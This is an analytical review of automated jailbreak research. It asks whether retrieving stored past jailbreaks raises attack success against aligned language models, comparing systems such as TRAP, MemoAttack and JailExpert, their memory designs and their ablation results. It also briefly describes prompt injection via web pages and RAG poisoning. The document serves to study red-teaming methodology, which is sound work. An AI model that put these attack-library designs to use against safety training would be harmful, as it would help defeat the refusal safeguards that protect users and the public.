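# Does retrieving earlier successful jailbreaks raise attack success against aligned language models?

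## The question and the terms it uses

A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers search for jailbreaks to fix a model's weaknesses, and software now does much of the searching. Some of these systems store successful attacks and retrieve them when composing new ones. It seems obvious that this should help, but it is hard to tell how much from published success rates, because a system that uses retrieval usually differs in several other ways from the systems it is compared with.

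### Safety training, jailbreaks and red teaming

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then from examples of instructions and good answers. In safety training, the developer then adjusts the model using human preferences between answers, or feedback from another AI model, so that it declines certain kinds of request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out.

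Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why these refusals can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an input can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more material than safety training, so a model can understand and act on an input that resembles nothing in its safety training. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts that the team tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same two reasons and attributes the second to the relatively limited data used in safety training.

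Wei and colleagues also point out that an attacker can often write a jailbreak without tailoring it to a particular request. A store of old attacks depends on this property, because attacks that relied on the details of one request would offer little to reuse on the next.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies still relied on manual red teaming, which cannot cover the range of situations a deployed model encounters. Automated red teaming divides the work into roles. An attacker model writes an input, the target model (the aligned model under test) responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a successful jailbreak. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate language model for each role. The judge can also be a person or a simple rule that looks for stock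 refusal phrases, and judges can disagree widely about the same attack.

The judge often does more than measure the success rate. In *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), one evaluator produces the reported success rate, guides the search from one attempt to the next, and determines which new attacks score high enough to enter the store. A lenient judge would therefore inflate the reported success rate and also fill the store with attacks that didn't work.

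### Retrieval in ordinary use, and with attacks in the store

Retrieval-augmented generation was developed to give a language model access to facts outside its own parameters. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. An encoder turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the text's position in a space where related texts should lie close together. A second encoder did the same for the user's question. The system fetched the passages that best matched the question, five or ten during training, and joined them to the question as input for the model that wrote the answer. An operator can correct or extend the collection without retraining the whole model.

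A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query with embedding $\mathbf{x}$ and a stored item with embedding $\mathbf{e}$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{e})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose the query is at (3, 4) and three unlabelled entries are at (6, 8), (4, 3) and (9, 0). Their similarities to the query are 1, 0.96 and 0.6, so a system that retrieves two entries takes those at (6, 8) and (4, 3). Lewis and colleagues ranked by the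 numerator alone, which would put (9, 0), scoring 27, ahead of (4, 3), scoring 24. The two methods give the same ranking whenever all the stored vectors have the same length.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh apply the cosine formula to a store of earlier attacks. The method is almost the same as in question answering, except that the attacker model, or a program that composes the input alongside it, replaces the model that answered questions. The target model receives only the finished input and has no access to the store.

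A passage on the right subject is likely to help with a factual question, but an old attack can concern a very similar request and still be useless, because it worked against a weaker model or because the judge wrongly scored it as a success. Retrieval systems for attacks therefore tend to store past results with each entry, and the selection rule (the rule that picks an entry for the present request) can weigh those results against similarity. Some stores hold whole attacks and others hold strategies abstracted from them, so what the query should resemble depends on the store.

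A red-teaming system can also add each new successful attack to its store and use that attack for the next request, whereas a system that answers questions from Wikipedia does not add its correct answers to Wikipedia. A store is growing if it gains new successes during a test and fixed if it does not change.

### Attack success rate, attempt budgets and ablations

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR. Researchers take a list of harmful requests from a benchmark, each of which counts as one goal, and allow the system a limited number of attempts at each. That limit is the attempt budget. In the form that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give for $n$ goals and a budget of $K$,

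$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{i,t})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\big].$$

Here $q_i$ is a goal, $y_{i,t}$ is the target model's response on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket contributes 1 to the sum if any attempt at that goal succeeded. The rate is therefore the share of goals with at least one success, which can be far from the share of responses that succeed. Suppose a system makes five attempts at each of four goals and succeeds five times on one goal, once on another and never on the remaining two. Six of the 20 responses are successes, or 30%, but the ASR is 50% because two of the four goals had a success. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR for each harmful behaviour as the share of test inputs that elicit it, which is closer to the 30% figure, so interpreting a reported ASR requires knowing which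 definition the paper uses.

Under the goal-based definition, a larger budget raises the ASR even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of $p=0.01$, where 90 attempts yield at least one success about 60% of the time. Attempts that build on one another are not independent, so the formula is only a guide to attacks with a store. The same team observed the effect when they put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model, with no jailbreak. In their main benchmark, a judge built on the Qwen3 model found no successes. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, the same judge counted a success on half of the requests.

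A memory system that makes many attempts has to outperform this kind of repetition before we can attribute any of its success to its store. Attempt limits also vary considerably between papers. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh allow ten attempts per goal, while *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 80, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

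An ablation is the more direct way to find out what a component does. Researchers rerun a system with that component removed or replaced and keep everything else the same. The difference in ASR between the two runs estimates what the component contributed. If removing the store also leaves the attacker model with shorter instructions or fewer attempts, the difference includes the effects of those changes too.

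### AdvBench and HarmBench

Two benchmarks supply most of the goals in this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, has 520 harmful requests in the set that attack papers use. Many experiments use only a fraction of them. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-goal subset from earlier work, chosen to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared their attack with others on all 520 goals but ran their ablations on 52. In a set of 50, each goal changes the ASR by two percentage points.

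Duplicate goals are a particular problem when an attack reuses its earlier successes. If two goals ask for nearly the same thing, a success on one gives the attack a nearly ready-made solution to the other, and the resulting gain is little evidence of how well the attack handles new requests. Zhang and colleagues shuffled AdvBench, set 100 goals aside as a bootstrap pool and evaluated on separate ones. That prevents exact overlap, but a random shuffle can still leave near-duplicates in both sets.

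HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, is broader, with 510 behaviours in seven subject categories that include cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 combine text with an image. The text behaviours comprise 200 short, self-contained requests much like AdvBench's, 100 that concern copyrighted material and 100 that refer to an accompanying passage of context. Attackers may not tune their methods on the 410 behaviours reserved for testing, or on behaviours with the same meaning. This rule is hard to reconcile with a store of jailbreaks that is designed to grow during the test.

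### From shared prompts to strategy libraries

People kept collections of successful jailbreaks before any software did. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. One of the sites, JailbreakChat, stored prompts with visitors' votes on how well each worked against ChatGPT, and readers chose which to use. The study also found that such a collection can lose value quickly. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10%.

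Yu and colleagues automated reuse in 2023 with GPTFuzzer. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a loop that mutates seed templates, as in fuzzing, the software-testing practice of feeding a program altered inputs until one breaks it. Other attacks of the period worked on one goal at a time. PAIR had an attacker model revise its input in response to the target's replies, and TAP extended this to a branching search. Neither system carried what it learned about one goal over to the next, so both could use attempts rediscovering the same approach.

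AutoDAN-Turbo, which first appeared in October 2024, keeps a library of strategies that it carries from one goal to the next and extends from its own attack logs. Liu and colleagues reported that its average attack success rate on HarmBench was 74.3% higher, in relative terms, than that of Rainbow Teaming, the strongest rival in their comparison, which uses eight strategies fixed in advance. Because they compared two whole systems, the result doesn't show how much of the lead comes from retrieval and how much from the attacker model, the long exploration that built the library, or the strategies themselves.

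Work in 2026 has moved towards managing the store's contents. Zhang and colleagues retire entries whose results decline, and *JailbreakSkill* (2026) uses records of failed attempts to write new entries.

### Two other problems with similar names

"Retrieval" and "attack" also appear together in research on a different danger, in which the targeted application does the retrieving. The application may read web pages or documents for a user, and someone can plant text in them to influence the model. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seller who hides such text on a product page so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. The user has asked for nothing harmful and may never notice.

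In poisoning, an attacker inserts false or manipulated documents into the document collection so that the system later retrieves them and answers wrongly. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites PoisonedRAG, which concerns this kind of knowledge corruption. A high success rate in either line of research is no evidence about attack stores, because the target model in a jailbreak test never reads the store and may not use retrieval at all.

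### Three claims to keep apart

"Retrieving earlier jailbreaks raises attack success" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own comparison.

The weakest claim is that a store helps. Researchers test it by comparing a system with and without the store, using the same goals, target model, judge and attempt budget. A gain in this test may have little to do with how the system retrieves entries. Liu and colleagues raised AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR on GPT-4-1106-turbo from 88.5% to 93.4% by adding seven human-designed strategies to its library, without changing how the system searched it.

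A stronger claim is that choosing the right jailbreaks from the store raises attack success. The proper control keeps the store but draws entries at random. If random entries do as well as the nearest or best-scoring ones, the attacker model is benefiting from seeing examples, and the selection rule adds nothing.

The last claim is that letting the store grow helps. Testing it requires comparing a fixed store with a growing one that starts with the same contents, and Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh built their system to run in either mode. When the store grows, the order of the goals matters, because the last goal in a benchmark can draw on successes from all the earlier ones, while the first has only the store's initial contents. They therefore kept the order fixed and describe their results as sequential red teaming rather than independent trials. An average over such a run combines goals that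 the system attacked with very different stores.

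## What is stored and how an entry is selected

Retrieval systems differ in whether their stores grow, what information they keep about earlier attacks, and the rules they use to search it, so a result for one system can be weak evidence about another.

Six systems show the range of approaches. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu and colleagues, 2024) stores strategies. JailExpert, from *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), stores past attacks with counts of their successes and failures. *PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) extends retrieval to multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over several messages in one conversation. The other three systems, also from 2026, are MemoAttack (Zhang and colleagues), the system in *JailbreakSkill*, and TRAP (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh).

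| System | What an entry holds | How the system selects | Store during the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Liu and colleagues | A named strategy, an example and the score gain that came with it | Similarity between the target's responses, then score gain | Fixed |
| JailExpert, Wang and colleagues | A past attack with success and failure counts | Similarity and past success rate, within groups of entries | Growing |
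| PLAGUE, Bhuiya and colleagues | A multi-turn plan and the questions that succeeded | Similarity between goals, with a random draw when few match | Growing |
| MemoAttack, Zhang and colleagues | A named strategy, examples and a record of results | Past record and context, then similarity for the examples | Growing, up to a size limit |
| *JailbreakSkill* | A written procedure and its results by risk category | Average judge score plus a bonus for little-tried entries | Fixed in the first stage, growing in the second |
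| TRAP, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh | A whole past prompt with its goal and judge score | A learned choice of strategy, then similarity weighted by judge score | Growing |

### Whole prompts, strategies and cases

TRAP has the simplest entries. Each contains a complete prompt, the goal it served, the judge's score and an embedding of the prompt. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh initially filled the store with successful outputs of other attack methods, public jailbreak examples and manually developed prompts. They then removed refusals, near-duplicates and text that directly encoded a benchmark goal. Any benefit from this store therefore depends partly on how good the other attack methods were.

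A whole prompt preserves every detail that might have made an attack work, along with many that did not matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that whole prompts are a poor unit for keeping records, because one mechanism can appear in many wordings and one prompt can mix several mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, each with a different wording. A store of whole prompts would hold 20 entries with one trial each, so the mechanism's 75% success rate would not appear in any entry. MemoAttack instead attaches results to a named strategy and merges near-duplicate strategies to pool their evidence.

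Abstracting a strategy requires judging why an attack worked, and that judgement can be wrong. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. To build its first library, AutoDAN-Turbo samples random pairs of attempts from its logs. If one attempt scored higher, a language model compares the two prompts and writes a name and definition for what improved. But the score may have risen by chance, or because of a difference the model did not identify. The entry records the score gain from that one comparison, and Liu and colleagues do not describe any count of later failures that could correct it.

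The procedures in *JailbreakSkill* are less tied to any particular attack. The team built the initial library of 16 procedures from research papers, code repositories and web resources, and deliberately left out the original prompts. Each entry contains instructions for altering a request and a description of when to use them. The system therefore starts a test with other people's published knowledge about jailbreaks, and only later draws on lessons from its own attempts.

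Each entry in PLAGUE's library contains a strategy's name and definition, along with the exact questions that led to a success, filed under the goal they served. Bhuiya and colleagues started the library with two strategies adapted from Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn attack.

JailExpert borrows its design from case-based reasoning, an older AI technique that solves a new problem by adapting the recorded solution to a similar one. Wang and colleagues write an entry as

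$$e=(I,J,A,s,f),$$

where $I$ is the original request, $J$ is the finished prompt, $A$ is the pattern that turned one into the other, and $s$ and $f$ count successes and failures. They collected the first cases by running four existing attack methods on JailbreakBench, a benchmark that they kept separate from their test goals.

When a pattern that represents a group of entries fails, JailExpert adds a failure to every entry that shares the pattern, and it treats successes the same way. One attempt can therefore change many entries' counts, so the counts are not independent records of individual attacks. Twenty entries with similar counts may reflect far fewer than 20 separate histories.

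### What similarity compares

Bhuiya and colleagues compare the new goal with the goals in the store, assuming that similar plans work on similar requests. PLAGUE accepts only matches above a minimum similarity and uses at most two. If it finds fewer than two, it draws a strategy at random from the library. Early in a run, when the library is small, many of the strategies it supplies may therefore be unrelated to the goal. Every plan in the library has succeeded at least once, but its later successes and failures do not affect whether it is chosen.

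AutoDAN-Turbo compares the target model's latest response with earlier responses, because a strategy that improved the score after a similar response may do so again. The system shortlists the entries with the most similar responses and ranks them by score gain. If even the best gain is small, it passes the strategies to the attacker model as examples of what to avoid.

This method needs a response to search with, and none exists before the first attempt at a goal, so AutoDAN-Turbo makes that attempt without a strategy from the library. If the first attempt succeeds, the goal counts towards the attack success rate even though retrieval played no part.

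Bhuiya and colleagues report "minimal retrieval" when they ran AutoDAN-Turbo. They suspect that a target's responses to similar goals are often dissimilar, so they matched goals instead. The explanation is plausible, but they give no retrieval counts. They also ran the system with only six rounds and two iterations of library building, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed up to 150 iterations per goal in each of five rounds. A much smaller library would offer fewer good matches whether the system compared responses or goals. Liu and colleagues mention no minimum similarity, so poor matching would probably return unsuitable strategies rather than none.

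Wang and colleagues look for similarity in how an attack changed a request. They subtract the embedding of the original request from the embedding of the finished prompt:

$$\Delta=\Phi(J)-\Phi(I),$$

where $\Phi$ is the embedding model. Suppose that two unrelated requests have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 5), and that the finished prompts are at (4, 2) and (3, 7). Both differences are (3, 2), so the attacks belong together even though the requests do not. JailExpert groups its entries by this difference and finds the most typical pattern in each group. For a new goal, it tries the groups in order of how well their typical patterns fit. If a pattern fails, it picks an individual entry from that group with high similarity and a strong success rate.

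### Similarity against past record

A close match can have a poor record, and an entry with a perfect record may have been tried only once. Suppose a store holds three unlabelled entries with these records.

| Entry | Similarity to the goal | Successes | Trials | Raw success rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.70 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

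A system that goes by similarity selects A, although it has failed in eight of its ten trials. The raw success rate selects C on the strength of a single trial. To allow for such small samples, one can add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each record, which gives a smoothed rate for $s$ successes in $n$ trials:

$$\hat p=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This selects B. The estimate $\hat p$ is also the expected success rate given the results, if every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before the first trial.

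Always selecting the highest smoothed rate has a drawback of its own. C might be better than B, but the system would have no way to find out if it never tried C again. MemoAttack deals with this through Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible success rate for each entry and ranks the entries by their draws. A long record allows only a narrow range of plausible rates, while a short record allows a wide one. For B and C, the chance that C draws the higher rate is

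$$P(\theta_C>\theta_B)=1-\frac{16\times17}{22\times23}\approx0.46.$$

C would therefore rank above B almost half the time, despite its lower smoothed rate. Two runs that start with the same store can also select different entries.

The rule in MemoAttack has more parts than this example. It draws one rate for making progress, meaning a rise in the judge's score, and another for final success, because some strategies get past a refusal without achieving the goal. It then adjusts the total for factors such as similarity to the goal, recent results and how often the system has recently used the strategy.

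Strategies that MemoAttack creates during a test begin with the same assumption as the smoothed rate. Strategies in its initial store begin with a much weaker assumption, under which one success in one trial would give an estimated rate above 0.99. The records of these initial strategies also start from favourable evidence, because during the preparatory phase Zhang and colleagues kept only changes that raised the score on goals where the attack eventually succeeded. The first choices in a test depend on these records, although later use can correct inflated ones.

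*JailbreakSkill* balances proven and little-tried entries without random draws. For procedure $j$ and risk category $r$, it computes

$$U_{j,r}=\bar z_{j,r}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N_r}{n_{j,r}}}.$$

The first term is the procedure's average judge score on goals in that category. The second is a bonus that shrinks as $n_{j,r}$ grows, where $n_{j,r}$ is the number of times the system has tried the procedure in that category. $N_r$ is the total number of trials of all procedures in the category, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the 31 trials in the table all fall in one category, with each success scoring 1 and each failure 0. C then ranks first for any positive $\beta$, because it has the highest average and, with the fewest trials, the largest bonus. The smoothed rate instead lowers C's score for having few trials.

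*JailbreakSkill* uses one shared record for all goals in a risk category rather than a similarity search. The system can therefore learn that a procedure suits one category better than another, but it cannot distinguish between goals within a category. In its first stage, it tries each procedure at most once per goal and stops at the first success or when the attempt budget runs out. If the budget covers the whole library, a better ranking can bring success sooner but can do little to change which goals the attack eventually succeeds on. The ranking matters more to the attack success rate when the budget is smaller than the library.

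### Choosing a strategy before retrieving an example

TRAP makes two selections, and only the second is retrieval in the usual sense. The first is from a tree of 164 strategies in 11 families, which Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh fixed before testing. A learned rule works down the tree from a broad family to one strategy, and choices that earn better judge scores become more likely. The rule does not take the goal as input, but what it learns on one goal carries over to the next, so it is also a form of memory.

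Once TRAP has a strategy, it searches its stored prompts for one that resembles the combination of goal and strategy. Stored judge scores affect the ranking only slightly. Among entries that qualify, a perfect score carries about 16% more weight than the lowest acceptable one. The score is set when the prompt enters the store, so failures on later goals do not lower it. TRAP does not search the store on every attempt, and when no entry is good enough, it submits its draft without an example.

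MemoAttack also selects strategies before examples. It ranks strategies by their success records and the context, then chooses among the examples attached to the selected strategies by comparing each example with the goal. The attacker model receives the strategy descriptions and the examples, but not the success records used in the ranking.

These designs affect what an ablation can show. Removing retrieval from TRAP takes away the examples but leaves the strategy tree and what the learned rule has picked up from earlier goals, whereas removing MemoAttack's memory takes away the strategies, their records and the examples. The second ablation would probably lower attack success more, even if the two systems were otherwise identical.

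### Examples without retrieval

An attacker model can also learn from earlier jailbreaks that were not chosen to suit its current goal. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) put four randomly chosen examples in the context of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and had it write new jailbreaks. These jailbreaks elicited harmful responses from DeepSeek-R1 itself and transferred to other aligned models, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

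This experiment used seeding without retrieval, since no rule matched the examples to the goals. It shows that a capable model can write working jailbreaks with a few examples in view, but not what retrieval adds. Measuring that would take a second run with the same attacker, goals and budget, but with four examples selected from the same collection by similarity or past record.

### Fixed and growing stores

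A store that is fixed during evaluation may still contain strategies developed on the test goals. Liu and colleagues built AutoDAN-Turbo's first library on 50 separate requests, then extended it over five rounds of attacks on HarmBench. They fixed the library only for the final evaluation, another round on HarmBench. They gave the competing attacks the same total number of iterations, which makes the comparison of effort fairer but doesn't remove the overlap in goals. They separately tested the library on requests from other datasets.

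The entries can also stay the same while their records change. In the first stage of *JailbreakSkill*, the 16 procedures are fixed but their scores update after every attempt, so the procedures are ranked differently for later goals than for earlier ones. TRAP has a mode in which the stored prompts are fixed but its learned choice of strategy continues to change. JailExpert changes its counts during attacks and adds new successful cases afterwards. The goals are not fully independent of one another in any of these three methods.

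The admission rule matters as much as the selection rule for stores that gain entries. TRAP counts a score of 7 out of 10 as a success but stores prompts that score 6.5 or higher, so some of its "successful examples" can fall just short of its own threshold for success. PLAGUE gives its evaluator different instructions for scoring attacks as they run and for computing the final success rate, so a plan can enter its library because of a response that would fail the final evaluation.

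In its second stage, *JailbreakSkill* looks for patterns among its failures, writes a candidate procedure and tries it on the unsolved goals. It keeps the procedure only if it succeeds on at least one of them. This test is lenient when many goals remain. A procedure with a 1% chance of success on each of 50 goals would pass about 39% of the time, since $1-0.99^{50}\approx0.39$. Its record would probably then lower its ranking, but it would stay in the library.

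MemoAttack has the most elaborate rules for removing entries. A new strategy starts on probation and joins the main pool after enough evidence or recent progress. If a strategy's results decline, the system retires it and tries it only occasionally. A retired strategy that succeeds again can return, but the system permanently stops selecting one that keeps failing. When the store reaches its maximum size, the system rejects weak new strategies and retires weak existing ones to make room.

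## What changes when retrieval is removed

Researchers test the value of a store of earlier attacks in different ways. One experiment removes only the step that retrieves an old attack, while others remove everything the system has learned or keep the store but choose from it at random. The reported drops in attack success rate (ASR) range from zero to around 60 percentage points, partly because of these differences.

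### Removing only the retrieved examples

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh came closest to testing retrieval alone. They ran TRAP against seven target models, once with retrieval from a fixed store of past prompts and once without retrieval. Both runs allowed up to ten attempts at each of 52 AdvBench goals and used the same 164 strategies, attacker model, judge and order of goals.

| Target model | ASR with a fixed store | ASR without retrieval | Goals solved, of 52 | Difference in goals |
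|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94.2% | 90.4% | 49 against 47 | +2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78.8% | 65.4% | 41 against 34 | +7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.4% | 88.5% | 47 against 46 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 98.1% | 50 against 51 | −1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.5% | 23.1% | 32 against 12 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.8% | 84.6% | 42 against 44 | −2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 against 0 | 0 |

Across the six models on which any attack succeeded, TRAP succeeded in 261 of 312 cases (83.7%) with retrieval and 234 (75.0%) without it. These counts are converted from the published rates, in which each goal accounts for 1.9 percentage points. Of the 27 extra successes, 20 came from GPT-4o-mini and seven from Llama 4 Scout. On the other four models, both runs succeeded in 188 of 208 cases, so the average gain of almost nine points does not describe any of the six models well.

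Retrieval had little room to help on those four models, because TRAP failed on only 20 of 208 cases without it, compared with 58 of 104 on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. The tie is therefore weak evidence that stored attacks are useless against the four models, and a harder set of goals might have shown a difference between the two runs. But a high failure rate did not guarantee that retrieval would help, since TRAP failed on 52 GPT-OSS-120B cases without retrieval and still failed on all of them with it.

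Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh also tested a version that relied on retrieval and had no strategy tree. It solved 29 goals on GPT-4o-mini and 39 on Llama 4 Scout, compared with 12 and 34 for the tree without retrieval. On the other four models combined, it had 130 successes, compared with 188 for the tree without retrieval. The two models on which it did better than the tree are the same two on which retrieval helped the full system. One plausible explanation for this concentration is that the store happened to contain prompts that suited those two models. The researchers credit the gains to the variety of successful examples in the initial store. They treat the version without a tree only as a reference point, because it changes both how the system picks a strategy and how it composes the prompt.

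Even without retrieval, the attacker could draw on earlier successful jailbreaks, because the strategies in the tree and their attached templates come from them. The comparison therefore measures how much retrieved examples add to those strategies and templates. Retrieval might add more for an attacker that started with neither.

The difference includes indirect effects as well as attempts in which an old prompt improved a new one. An example that raises the judge's score on one goal also affects which strategies TRAP is more likely to use on later goals. When the search stalls or retrieval finds nothing useful, TRAP may have its attacker model redraft a prompt, which could make up for some of the missing examples and reduce the difference. The ablation measures the net effect, which is what someone deciding whether to include a retrieval step would want to know.

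In the same experiment, with retrieval in both runs and a smaller set of 36 strategies, arranging the strategies as a tree produced 247 successes and presenting them as a flat list produced 241. The smaller tree with retrieval also did better than the full tree without it, which had 234 successes. GPT-4o-mini again accounts for much of that difference, with 21 goals against 12. For this system, the retrieved examples seem to have mattered more than the hierarchy it is named after.

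Each figure in the table comes from one run. In a separate check, repeated runs of TRAP's main version on GPT-4o-mini differed by up to ten points, so differences of one or two goals in the table are weak evidence of an effect, though a difference of 20 is hard to dismiss. The ablation supports the claim that a store can help against some targets. It doesn't show whether the most similar prompt helps more than any other successful prompt would, because it has no run in which TRAP drew entries at random.

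### Removing everything the system remembers

Zhang and colleagues removed much more. They tested MemoAttack on Qwen3.5 with 150 AdvBench goals and up to 80 attempts at each, then repeated the test with four reduced versions of MemoAttack. The table shows how many goals each version solved within 80 attempts and within the first 20.

| Version of MemoAttack | Solved within 80 attempts | Solved within 20 attempts |
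|---|---|---|
| Full system | 140 | 135 |
| No memory | 108 | 31 |
| Memory with random selection | 118 | 38 |
| No new or adapted strategies | 129 | 75 |
| No rules for promoting and retiring strategies | 123 | 58 |

Without its memory, the system solved 32 fewer goals, and its success rate fell from 93.3% to 72.0%. The full system solved 34 goals that the version without memory missed, and the reverse happened only twice.

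This ablation removed much more than a retrieval step. The system lost its strategies, their records and their examples, so it no longer had material to adapt into new strategies. It became an ordinary branching search that refines prompts for one goal at a time. The 21-point drop measures the value of all of that knowledge, and attributing any part of the drop to retrieval would require a further comparison.

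An ablation is more informative than a comparison with a rival system, because the two systems may differ in more than memory. TAP, which carries nothing from one goal to the next, solved 79 of the same 150 goals within the same budget. MemoAttack solved 61 more goals than TAP with memory and 29 more without it, so nearly half of its lead came from something else in its design.

The size of the drop also depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. In the same runs, the full system was 104 goals (69 percentage points) ahead of the version without memory after 20 attempts, but 32 goals (21 points) ahead after 80. With more attempts, the version without memory succeeded on many goals that the full system had solved early. TRAP allowed ten attempts. The larger drop for MemoAttack therefore isn't evidence that its retrieval is better, because the two studies differ in the number of attempts,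 the target models and what they removed.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, removed only their system's memory of past attacks. The system has a library of twelve attack methods, four supplied by people and eight that it implemented itself after searching research papers. A language model chooses a method for each request. It consults the memory for similar earlier requests and the attacks used on them, and for running success rates of individual attacks and combinations. On HarmBench, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 69% with the memory and 43% without it.

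Without memory, the language model still had every attack method in the library and could choose among them using general knowledge. The 26-point difference therefore reflects the value of knowing which attacks worked before more than the value of the attacks themselves. Extra attempts do not explain the difference, because the version without memory used more queries on average, 24 against 16. Either the lookup of similar past requests or the running success rates could account for most of the gain, because the comparison does not separate them. The memory also records which attacks have already been tried on the current request. If the run without memory lost that record too, part of the difference reflects ordinary feedback within a single request.

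AutoRedTeamer's memory fills up as the test proceeds. In a run against Llama-3.1-70B, Zhou and colleagues noted that the system was still exploring different attacks in the first tenth of the requests, when it had no records to consult. By the last tenth, it had shifted towards methods it had used little at first. An average over the whole run includes those early requests, so it may understate what a full memory contributes.

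*ASTRA* (2025), which sorts strategies into effective, promising and ineffective libraries, also ablates retrieval separately. Removing the effective library cut the average ASR to 58.6%, and removing retrieval caused a larger drop. The larger drop makes sense because the system can't use any of the three libraries without retrieval. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how much attack success depends on retrieving the right strategy.

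Wang and colleagues ran their ablations of JailExpert on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo. Both models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Removing the store of past cases lowered the attack success rate the most, by over 60% on GPT-4-Turbo. This figure could mean percentage points or a share of the original rate, but the two are almost the same because JailExpert's usual rate on that model was 96%. The size of the drop is unsurprising, since JailExpert attacks mainly by reusing old cases.

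Another JailExpert ablation is more informative about retrieval. Wang and colleagues removed the step that searches for an individual entry when a group's typical pattern fails. Performance fell notably, even though the system kept its store, its groups and their typical patterns. Removing updates to the store, or the method for finding a typical pattern, mattered when the query budget was small and progressively less as the system worked through more groups.

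### Keeping the store and choosing at random

Testing random selection separates the benefit of having stored strategies from the benefit of choosing among them well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, MemoAttack solved 108 goals without memory, 118 when it selected from memory at random, and 140 with its normal selection rule. On these figures, access to stored strategies accounts for 10 of the 32 extra goals and better selection for the other 22.

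How strategies are selected seems to matter even more when the attacker model has few attempts. Within the first 20 attempts, it solved only seven more goals with random selection than with no memory, and 97 more with the normal rule than with random selection. An attacker model with a large collection of strategies can waste many attempts on strategies that don't suit the goal or the target.

The effects of the store and of selection can be separated only approximately, because the strategies a run selects affect what it stores. A run with random selection adapts and retires different strategies, so by the last goals the two runs were probably drawing on different collections. The normal selection rule also combines past success with similarity and other factors, and replacing them all with random choice does not show which of them matters. A run that ranked strategies by similarity alone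 would have helped show whether considering past success adds anything.

*JailbreakSkill* provides a cleaner test of ranking by past results, because its store does not change during the first stage and it does no similarity search. It compared two versions of the system, each with the same 16 written procedures and up to ten attempts per goal. One version ranked the procedures by past results, as the system normally does, and the other ordered them randomly.

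| Target model | AdvBench, random order | AdvBench, by record | HarmBench, random order | HarmBench, by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 56.8% | 66.4% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.1% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.0% | 93.6% | 99.0% |
| MAGIC-14B | 71.3% | 95.6% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
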